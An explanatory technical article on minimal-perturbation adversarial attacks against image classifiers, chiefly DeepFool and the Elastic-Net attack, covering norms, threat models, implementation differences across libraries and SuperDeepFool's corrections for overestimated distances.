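# DeepFool and the Elastic-Net attack: finding the smallest image changes that fool a classifier

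## What a minimal-perturbation attack measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A minimal-perturbation attack is an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure robustness, and a classifier counts as robust if only a large change fools it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced one such attack, and *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduced another, the Elastic-Net attack.

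*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described adversarial examples in image classifiers. Random noise is a poor way to find them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack instead uses the classifier's internals to search directly for failures.

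### From pixels to a decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels becomes a vector x with h·w entries, and a colour image becomes a vector three times as long, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each entry runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity). Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so dividing by 255 converts them to this scale. Papers in this area often use three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

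From x the network computes one score per class, the logit. Write fₖ(x) for the logit of class k; the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

For example, the softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It never changes the order of the classes, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

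The gradient of a logit with respect to the input, ∇fₖ(x), is a vector whose entry for pixel i is the rate at which the score of class k rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose the score of the predicted class is 1.0 higher than the next-highest score, and the gradient of that difference has the entry −2 at some pixel. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 then reduces the difference to roughly 0.8. This is approximate because the network is not linear, and the gradient describes it well only close to x. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and benchmarks of attacks count each pass as one query.

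An image for which the top two logits tie lies on the decision boundary. A minimal-perturbation attack tries to find out how far x is from the nearest point of that boundary. In symbols, with r for the perturbation added to the image:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to class(x + r) ≠ class(x) and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

Published definitions of the problem differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues leave the pixel limits out of their formal statement. They also require a change from the predicted class, while Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, require any class other than the true one. Under the true-label definition, images that the classifier already gets wrong need no change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack on 20% of the images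 has size zero. These zeros lower the average distance, so readers comparing two averages need to know whether each one includes them.

### Four ways to measure a change

The bars in ‖r‖ stand for a norm, which turns the perturbation r into one number. For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p); ℓ0, by convention, counts the nonzero entries. The table gives the four usual norms for the three-pixel perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4) and for two ways of altering a 784-pixel MNIST digit.

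| Norm | Rule | (0.3, 0, −0.4) | One pixel changed by 1 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of nonzero entries | 2 | 1 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 1 | 7.84 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change | 0.4 | 1 | 0.01 |

Which alteration of the digit is smaller depends on the norm. The single flipped pixel is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the faint haze over the whole image is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An attack that minimises ℓ0 will therefore alter a few pixels as strongly as it needs to. The ℓ1 norm counts each unit of change equally wherever it falls, and minimising it in practice leaves many pixels untouched. Chen and colleagues describe it as a convex stand-in for ℓ0, and convexity makes it easier to minimise. The ℓ2 norm squares each change, which gives large changes to single pixels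 more weight, so minimising it spreads the change out in small amounts. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so once one pixel has moved by some amount, every other pixel can move as far without increasing the norm.

Papers also use different units, which causes confusion. Some measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead divide the ℓ2 size of each perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image and average the ratios. A perturbation of size 0.5 on an image of length 10 enters their average as 0.05. Comparing that average with an absolute distance requires knowing the lengths of the images.

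Carlini and Wagner treat these norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two images look to a person. Carlini and colleagues call attacks bounded by an ℓp norm a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend measuring them, arguing that a classifier that fails against small changes of this kind will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. However, a large minimal perturbation in ℓ2 does not guarantee that the classifier will withstand a rotated image or a sticker.

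### The threat model

A distance means little until the evaluator has stated the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues call these assumptions the threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the same properties, and also by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle.

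An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, and a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the true untargeted minimum cannot exceed the true targeted minimum for the same image and norm. DeepFool is untargeted. Chen and colleagues ran EAD mostly with targets because they considered that the harder test, though they also give an untargeted version. A DeepFool distance and a targeted EAD distance are therefore solutions to different problems. Targeted results also depend on how the target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

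To specify the attacker's capabilities, the evaluator has to choose a norm and decide whether to limit the size of the perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families according to whether they have such a limit. A fixed-budget attack searches for the perturbation that causes the worst error within a distortion limit ε. A minimum-norm attack has no preset limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. DeepFool and EAD are both minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack is usually scored by its success rate at ε, the share of images for which it finds an adversarial perturbation no larger than ε.

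Attackers may know everything about a model, nothing, or something in between. With full (white-box) access, an attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute the gradients that DeepFool and EAD both need. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, whose gradients may be unavailable. This often works. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) cites a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that classifiers with different architectures or different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume the attacker has full access, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

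### Why the result is an upper bound

If an attack changes a prediction with a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5, the true minimum for that image is at most 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.3 might also have worked. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum, but a failed attack gives none. Attacks can only overestimate the minimum, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

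Proving a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists, is much harder. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did it for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, using a verification program called Reluplex. At the time, such programs could handle only a few hundred neurons. The strong Carlini-Wagner attack came within about 12% of the proven ℓ∞ minimum on average. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Restarting it from random points nearby did not help much.

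Those were small gaps on a tiny network. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) presents an attack that found ℓ0 and ℓ1 adversarial examples up to one to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from two earlier attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but they believe its perturbations are good approximations.

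The robustness curve is the natural summary for a whole test set. It plots the share of images the classifier still gets right against the allowed distortion ε. If an attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 for four images that were all classified correctly at the start, the curve is at 50% at ε = 0.5, 25% at ε = 1.0, and zero from ε = 1.6 onwards. The attack's success rate at any ε is 100% minus the curve's value. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one distance per image, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives one point per run. Each distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it.

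Comparing two classifiers at a single point on the curve can mislead, because their curves may cross. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published defences at values of ε other than the usual one, and 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2.

A success rate of 100% is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of a minimum-norm attack. With no limit on distortion, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier will correctly change its answer. The useful measurement is how much distortion the attack needed. A success rate that stays low at a huge distortion suggests that the test is broken. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examines such a case. The evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, had reported that attacks with an ℓ∞ distortion of 2.0 succeeded less than 30% of the time. Pixels run only from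 0 to 1, so an attacker with a limit of 1.0 can already replace the image with any other image. The rate was low because the attacks did not work, and the 2023 paper's new attack reached over 90% targeted success at a distortion of 0.25.

### The attacks for comparison, and the two gaps

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constrained problem with a penalised one. They minimised c·‖r‖₂² plus a loss that falls as the network's prediction moves towards a chosen wrong class, kept the pixels in range, and searched for the value of c that gave the closest adversarial example. The method finds small perturbations but must solve a series of optimisation problems for each image.

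The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes one gradient of the training loss J and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss: r = ε·sign(∇J(x)). Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first posted DeepFool in November 2015. They considered the method of Szegedy and colleagues too slow for large datasets and the fast gradient sign method too coarse, and they wanted distances accurate enough to compare classifiers on ImageNet. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats. To show that coarse distances do harm, they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on fast-gradient examples and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast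 gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the retraining and missed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. They judged these errors against DeepFool's own measurements, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

Stronger attacks followed within two years. The iterated fast gradient sign method takes many small steps and, after each one, clips the total change so that no pixel moves by more than ε. Carlini, Katz and colleagues treat projected gradient descent as another name for this procedure. They associate it with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which is also a main source for adversarial training, the practice of training a classifier on adversarial examples so that it resists them. This procedure is a fixed-budget attack, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack of 2016 is a minimum-norm attack. It minimises the distortion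 plus a constant times a penalty on the logits that falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner built versions for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

That list does not include the ℓ1 norm, a gap Chen and colleagues set out to fill with EAD, first posted in September 2017. Engineers had long used the ℓ1 norm to remove noise from images and recover sparse signals, but according to Chen and colleagues, nobody had rigorously explored adversarial examples based on it. EAD adds an ℓ1 penalty to the ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and when the weight of that penalty is zero, the two attacks have the same objective.

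## Running DeepFool step by step

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. DeepFool applies that formula to a series of linear approximations of a neural network. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes it as one of the earliest attempts to exploit the fact that deep networks are close to linear.

### Two classes and a flat boundary

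A linear classifier with two classes can use a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the image, w holds one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, we multiply each pixel by its weight and add up the results. The classifier chooses one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a hyperplane, which is a straight line if the image has two pixels, a plane if it has three, and the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions.

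Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and the attack needs the shortest. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that |w·r| can never exceed ‖w‖₂·‖r‖₂. Any r that reaches the boundary must therefore have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and it has exactly that length only if it points along w. This leaves one solution:

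r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

Geometrically, the image moves to the boundary at a right angle.

### The nearest of several boundaries

With more than two classes, the current class A has a boundary with each rival. For a rival k, DeepFool needs the gap in scores and the difference in gradients:

f′ₖ = fₖ(x) − f_A(x)  and  w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_A(x)

The gap f′ₖ is negative as long as A scores higher than k. The gradient difference w′ₖ replaces the w of the two-class case, so the distance to the boundary between A and k is |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₂. In a linear classifier, flat faces enclose the region where A wins. The attack calculates this distance for every rival class and steps to the nearest face. It crosses no other boundary before reaching that face, because all the others are at least as far away.

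Suppose an image has two pixels, on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Class B trails A by 10, with a gradient difference of (3, 4). Class C trails by only 6, with a gradient difference of (2, 0). The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so B's boundary is 10/5 = 2 away. The vector (2, 0) has length 2, so C's boundary is 6/2 = 3 away. B is nearer even though C has the higher score, because B catches up faster as the image changes. The step towards B is

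r = (10/25)·(3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)

This perturbation has length 2 and raises B's score relative to A's by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, which closes the gap. C gains 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 on A and still trails it by 3.6. An attack that always targeted the class with the second-highest score would have chosen C and returned a perturbation 50% longer.

### The same step in other norms

Adapting the step to another norm requires knowing the most that class B can gain from a perturbation of size 1. Under ℓ∞, both pixels can change by 1, so B can gain 3 + 4 = 7. Under ℓ1, the two pixels share a total change of 1, and B gains the most, 4, when all of it goes to the second pixel. Under ℓ2, the most B can gain is 5. These gains are, respectively, the ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the gradient difference. In each case, the norm that gives the gain is called the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The distance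 is the gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient difference.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Distance to B | Distance to C | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 10/5 = 2 | 6/2 = 3 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 6/2 = 3 | (1.43, 1.43) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 10/4 = 2.5 | 6/2 = 3 | (0, 2.5) |

B is nearest in all three rows, but the norm can also change which class is nearest. If C trailed by 4.8, its boundary would be 2.4 away in every norm, because only one pixel affects it. B would still be nearer under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but not under ℓ1.

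Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule. To minimise the ℓp norm, set q = p/(p − 1), choose the rival j with the smallest |f′ⱼ|/‖w′ⱼ‖_q, and change each pixel i by

rᵢ = |f′ⱼ| · |w′ⱼ,ᵢ|^(q−1) · sign(w′ⱼ,ᵢ) / ‖w′ⱼ‖_q^q

where w′ⱼ,ᵢ is the entry of w′ⱼ for pixel i. The rule follows from Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy-Schwarz to other pairs of norms. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and every pixel with a nonzero gradient difference moves by the same amount. The fast gradient sign method also moves all pixels equally, but its user has to choose the amount, whereas DeepFool works it out from the gap. The formula for q divides by zero at p = 1. As p approaches 1, the step approaches the one in the table, with the whole change on the most sensitive pixel. On a real image that pixel soon reaches black or white, which makes the plain ℓ1 version awkward to use.

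### Repeating the step on a neural network

In a neural network the boundaries curve and the gradients change from point to point. DeepFool calculates the gaps and gradient differences at the current image, steps as if the network were linear, and recalculates. The ℓ2 version runs as follows:

1. Record the class A that the network predicts for the original image x, and set x₀ = x.
2. Compute the logits at the current image xᵢ. If the network no longer predicts A, go to line 7.
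3. For every other class k, compute the gap f′ₖ and the gradient difference w′ₖ at xᵢ.
4. Choose the class j with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₂.
5. Compute the step rᵢ = |f′ⱼ|·w′ⱼ/‖w′ⱼ‖₂².
6. Set xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ and return to line 2.
7. Add up all the steps, multiply the sum by 1 + η, and add the result to x.

A stays fixed throughout, but the attack selects j again in each pass, so it may move toward one class at first and end in another.

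With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With a single unknown, Newton's method follows the tangent line to where it reaches zero, a step of −f/f′, where f′ is the derivative. An image gives one equation with hundreds or thousands of unknowns, so the linear approximation reaches zero along a hyperplane, and DeepFool takes the shortest step to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this as the normal flow method and note that it is also gradient descent with an automatic step size.

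Newton's method converges quickly near a solution, which helps explain why DeepFool needs so few steps. But Newton's method finds a point where f(x) = 0, which may not be the one closest to the original image. Each step is the shortest path from the current image to the approximate boundary, but the sum of the steps may be larger than the smallest change that would fool the classifier.

### Why the attack needs an overshoot

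To see how the steps behave on a curved boundary, let x and y be two pixel values, again without limits, and let the score be f = 4 − x² − y². The score is zero on a circle of radius 2, positive inside and negative outside. The boundary point nearest to the starting point (4, 0) is (2, 0), at a distance of 2. The gradient is (−2x, −2y), and its y-component is zero when y = 0, so every step runs along the x-axis.

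| Pass | x | Score f | Gradient length | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −2.25 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.05 | −0.2025 | 4.1 | 0.0494 |
| 4 | 2.0006 | −0.0024 | 4.0012 | 0.0006 |

The remaining distance shrinks from 2 to 0.5, 0.05, 0.0006 and then about 0.0000001, but it never reaches zero. Along this line the score curves below its tangent, so the true score is still slightly negative where the tangent reaches zero. In exact arithmetic, the attack could run forever without changing the predicted class.

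Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deal with this by setting the overshoot η to 0.02, which lengthens the total perturbation by 2%. After three steps on the circle the total is 1.9994. Multiplying by 1.02 gives 2.039 and puts the image at x = 1.961, inside the circle. The final perturbation is about 2% longer than the minimum. A smaller η would reduce this excess, but the attack would have to get closer to the boundary before the extra length could carry the image across.

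### Where implementations apply the overshoot

The published algorithm applies the overshoot once, at the end, but decides when to stop by testing the image without the overshoot. In the circle example, that test would never succeed, so working code needs another way to stop.

The Center for Digital Trust's project catalogue (C4DT, 2019) lists the original DeepFool code in MATLAB and Python and marks the project inactive. *deepfool.py*, a PyTorch version on GitHub, appears to follow the original Python code. It applies the overshoot inside the loop. After each step, it multiplies the running total by 1.02, adds the result to the original image, and uses the new image to test the class and compute the next gradients. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, applies the overshoot after the loop, as in the published algorithm, and adds 0.00001 to every gap to keep the steps from shrinking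 to zero. Both describe the overshoot as a termination criterion, but this is accurate only for *deepfool.py*, because the CleverHans loop never uses it.

| Version | Rivals it compares | Overshoot | Small constant | Pixel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | All | Once, after the loop | None | None |
| *deepfool.py* | From the top 10 classes at the original image | In every pass | 0.0001 added to each step length | None |
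| CleverHans | From the top 10 classes at the current image | Once, after the loop | 0.00001 added to each gap | Clips to [0, 1] in every pass |

The difference affects the reported distance. On the circle, where the true minimum is 2, *deepfool.py* crosses the boundary in its third pass with a perturbation of about 2.0005. CleverHans, with its pixel limits set wide enough not to interfere, crosses in its fourth pass and then adds the 2%, giving about 2.04. In the linear example both would return about 2.04, because the first step lands on the boundary and both add the overshoot to it. Two DeepFool results can therefore differ by 1% or 2% because of the code alone.

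Some descriptions omit the overshoot. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), the report on another PyTorch library, gives an update formula without one, and its sample call allows three steps. On the circle, three steps without overshoot would stop at 2.0006 with the class unchanged. The formula also uses the image's true label where the original algorithm uses the predicted class. The two are the same for a correctly classified image, but if the network already misclassifies the image, the formula can push it further into the wrong class. It is safer to leave misclassified images out of the attack and deal with them separately.

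### Logits, candidates and the iteration limit

DeepFool should work on logits rather than softmax probabilities. In the linear example with only classes A and B, the logit gap is 10, and DeepFool correctly finds a distance of 2. After the softmax, A has a probability of about 0.99995, which small changes to the image barely alter. The gap in probabilities is almost 1, but its gradient has a length of only about 0.00045. Dividing the gap by that length gives a first step of roughly 2,200. The code in *deepfool.py* is meant to take a network's outputs before the softmax, and CleverHans also uses the model's logits. Foolbox, a third attack library, uses logits by default and offers cross-entropy as an alternative. If that option compares the classes' log-probabilities, it gives the same step as logits, because the softmax's denominator cancels in the subtraction.

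Considering fewer candidate classes makes DeepFool faster but can make it overestimate the smallest distance. In the linear example, an attack with only two candidates would consider A and C, miss B, and return a distance of 3 instead of 2. CleverHans, Foolbox and *deepfool.py* all default to ten candidates, which in CleverHans and *deepfool.py* means the current class and nine rivals. Foolbox's documentation describes a small number as usually sufficient and much faster. The default covers every class in a ten-class dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-10, but leaves out 990 of ImageNet's 1,000. An evaluator can rerun a sample of images with 50 or 100 candidates to see whether the distances fall.

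The usual limit is 50 iterations in CleverHans, *deepfool.py*, Foolbox and ARES, another attack library. Most images should need far fewer, so any that reach the limit are worth checking. CleverHans and *deepfool.py* return the current image at that point, whether or not its class has changed. Evaluators should run every returned image through the classifier again and count the failures separately, because the length of a failed perturbation is not an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the classifier.

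The norm also needs checking. ARES supports both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but defaults to ℓ∞. The CleverHans version supports only ℓ2, and Foolbox provides a separate attack for each norm.

### Keeping the pixels valid

The published algorithm has no pixel limits, so it can produce an image with values below 0 or above 1. Clipping the image afterwards removes part of the perturbation and may restore the original class. Clipping in every pass avoids this, because later passes can make up for what was removed.

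Suppose a two-pixel image has the values (0.9, 0.3), and class B's score trails the current class's by 1, with a gradient difference of (3, 4). The unrestricted step is (0.12, 0.16), which would take the first pixel to 1.02. Clipping limits that pixel to 1, so B gains only 0.94 and still trails by 0.06. Each later pass computes a step for both pixels, but only the second can change, so the pass closes 64% of the remaining gap. The total approaches (0.1, 0.175), the smallest valid perturbation in this case. Its length is 0.202, compared with 0.2 for the unrestricted step, but the attack needs several passes to approach it even though the classifier is linear.

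CleverHans clips the image but keeps adding up the unclipped steps, so its running total can be larger than the actual change to the image. The correct distance is the length of the difference between the returned image and the original.

Pretrained networks often expect normalised images, made by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a pixel change of 0.1 becomes 0.4 after normalisation, and the reported distance is four times too large. Kim advises scaling images to [0, 1] and putting the normalisation into a layer of the model. The attack then works on real pixel values, and its clipping limits are correct.

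Saving the result as an ordinary image file can also undo the attack, because it rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that some adversarial perturbations are too small to survive this rounding. DeepFool's are especially vulnerable because it stops just past the boundary. If the adversarial images have to work as files, the evaluator should round them before checking the classifier's output.

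Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library version and every attack setting. For DeepFool, these settings are the norm, η, the number of candidates, the iteration limit and the pixel range.

### What a run costs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually fooled the network in fewer than three iterations. Each iteration takes a lot of computation, however, because it needs a separate gradient for each candidate class. With ten candidates, *deepfool.py* makes ten backward passes and one forward pass per iteration, plus two forward passes at the start. An image that takes two iterations therefore needs 24 passes. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, the same image would need 2,004 passes. The fast gradient sign method needs two passes per image.

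Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the attacks on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration. On a small convolutional MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, the fast gradient sign method took 20, and the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 4 seconds. On the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds, the fast gradient sign method took 0.18, and the Szegedy method took more than 50.

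ARES's documentation recommends DeepFool only for tasks with few classes, because the attack needs the gradient of every logit. That advice is too strict if the user limits the candidate classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network with a thousand classes, using a modest GPU. This was ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method took. Computing a thousand separate gradients per iteration would probably have taken far longer, which suggests that they limited the candidate classes too.

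DeepFool is harder to run on many images at once than attacks that need only one gradient per image. Kim's 2020 implementation computes the gradients for each image in a batch separately, which slows it down. CleverHans processes the batch together but keeps computing gradients for every image until the last one changes class or reaches the limit. The February 2025 release of *Adversarial Library* (2025) added a parallel version that stops separately for each image, so one slow image no longer delays the rest.

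## Where DeepFool overestimates the distance, and how to correct it

Much of DeepFool's speed comes from stopping as soon as the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it greedy, meaning that no later step revises an earlier one. After the first step, the original image's position no longer affects the direction. The attack can therefore go too far past the boundary, and it can also move toward a point on the boundary that isn't the closest to the original image.

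### Going too far

The circle f = 4 − x² − y² shows the first error if the attack starts inside it, at (1, 0). The nearest boundary point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. The score at the start is 3 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so DeepFool takes a step of 3/2 = 1.5 and lands at (2.5, 0). The score there is −2.25, so the class has changed and the attack stops. Its perturbation is 50% longer than the minimum, and the 2% overshoot then lengthens it to 1.53.

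The step is too long because the score falls faster as the image moves outwards, while the tangent at (1, 0) has a constant slope. In the earlier run from outside the circle, each step fell short and later steps made up the difference, but here DeepFool stops after the first crossing, at (2.5, 0). One more step would have brought the image back to (2.05, 0).

A line search corrects this overestimate by keeping the perturbation's direction and looking for the shortest length that still changes the class. Half of the step from (1, 0) reaches 1.75, where the class is unchanged, and three quarters reaches 2.125, where it changes. Repeatedly halving the interval between them converges to the true boundary at 2. Each trial takes one forward pass.

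In *SuperDeepFool* (previously titled *Revisiting DeepFool*), Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured how often this error occurs by running DeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and scaling each perturbation down. The share of fooled images fell sharply only at about 90% of the full length, whereas shrinking minimal perturbations by any amount would have restored the original class. In a separate test on four CIFAR-10 networks, a line search shortened DeepFool's distances by 15% to 19%.

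### Heading for the wrong point

The shortest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, because otherwise sliding its end point along the boundary would bring it closer to the original image. The perturbation is therefore parallel to the score's gradient at the point of contact, since that gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. DeepFool adds up gradients from points along the way, and their sum can have a different direction.

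DeepFool can overestimate the distance even if the boundary is flat. For the score f = x(2 + y) and the starting point (1, 0), the nearest boundary is the line x = 0, so the minimal perturbation is (−1, 0), with length 1. But the gradient at the starting point is (2, 1), because raising y also raises the score.

| Pass | Current point | Score | Gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) | (−0.8, −0.4) |
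| 2 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.32 | (1.6, 0.2) | (−0.197, −0.025) |
| 3 | (0.003, −0.425) | 0.005 | (1.575, 0.003) | (−0.003, −0.000) |

The steps add up to about (−1, −0.425), a perturbation of length 1.086 before the overshoot. The later gradients point almost straight at the boundary, but DeepFool never removes the sideways movement from the first step. A line search does not help, because a shorter perturbation in this direction would not reach the boundary.

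Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured this misalignment by computing the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. A cosine of 1 means the two are parallel. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, which is an angle of about 27 degrees. It was only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, two much deeper networks, or angles of roughly 80 degrees. Some of the misalignment may come from DeepFool overshooting the boundary, since they took the gradient at the perturbed image and not exactly on the boundary.

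### SuperDeepFool: project, then run again

SuperDeepFool adds a correction for direction to the original algorithm:

1. Record the class A that the network predicts for the original image x₀, and set x = x₀.
2. Run DeepFool from x until the class changes from A to some class j. Call the result x̃.
3. Compute the gradient difference at x̃: w = ∇fⱼ(x̃) − ∇f_A(x̃).
4. Project the total perturbation onto w, and set x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²]·w.
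5. If the network still predicts A at x, return to line 2. Otherwise, return x − x₀.

Line 4 keeps the part of the perturbation that runs along the estimated normal and discards the rest, so it never makes the perturbation longer. In the flat-boundary example, w points along the x-axis once DeepFool has reached the boundary. Ignoring the overshoot, the projection turns (−1, −0.425) into (−1, 0), the exact minimum. If the boundary is curved, the projected image may fall back into class A, and DeepFool then starts again from there.

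The projection cannot correct the example from inside the circle. At (2.5, 0) the normal already points along the perturbation, so line 4 changes nothing and the attack returns a distance of 1.5. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore add a line search at the end. It helps DeepFool more than SuperDeepFool. On a normally trained WRN-28-10, it reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool's from 0.10 to 0.09. The remaining gap between 0.16 and 0.09 suggests that direction was the larger of DeepFool's two errors on that network.

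They also varied how often the attack projects. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool had a median distance of 0.15 and used 14 gradient computations per image. Projecting after every DeepFool step gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and projecting after every third step gave 0.11 with 30. Projecting only once the class had changed, as in the algorithm above, gave 0.10 with 32. Projecting three times after each DeepFool step reduced the distance only to 0.14, probably because repeated projections keep shortening the perturbation and undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

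The next table gives median ℓ2 distances from the main comparison, with gradient computations per image in brackets. FAB is another attack derived from DeepFool, and ALMA adjusts the balance between distortion and misclassification as it runs.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | FAB | ALMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.12 (90,000) |
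| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (900) | 0.10 (100) | 0.21 (82,667) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (900) | 0.85 (100) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| MNIST, network trained for robustness | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.26 (1,000) | No median (90,000) |

DeepFool's median distance is about three times SuperDeepFool's on the two normally trained networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack also beats DeepFool on CIFAR-10, with less than half its distance, but needs thousands of times as many gradients. Despite this extra computation, it fooled fewer than 5% of the images on the MNIST network. DeepFool fooled 93% of them, but its median distance of 5.31 would have made the network look four times as robust as ALMA's results showed it to be.

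These results come from the developers of SuperDeepFool, one of whom also invented DeepFool. The gradient counts somewhat favour SuperDeepFool because it stops by itself, whereas ALMA and FAB ran for a fixed number of iterations and may have found most of their improvement earlier. DeepFool's distance for a normally trained WRN-28-10 is 0.26 in the main comparison but 0.19 in the line-search test, so it is safer to compare attacks within one test than across several.

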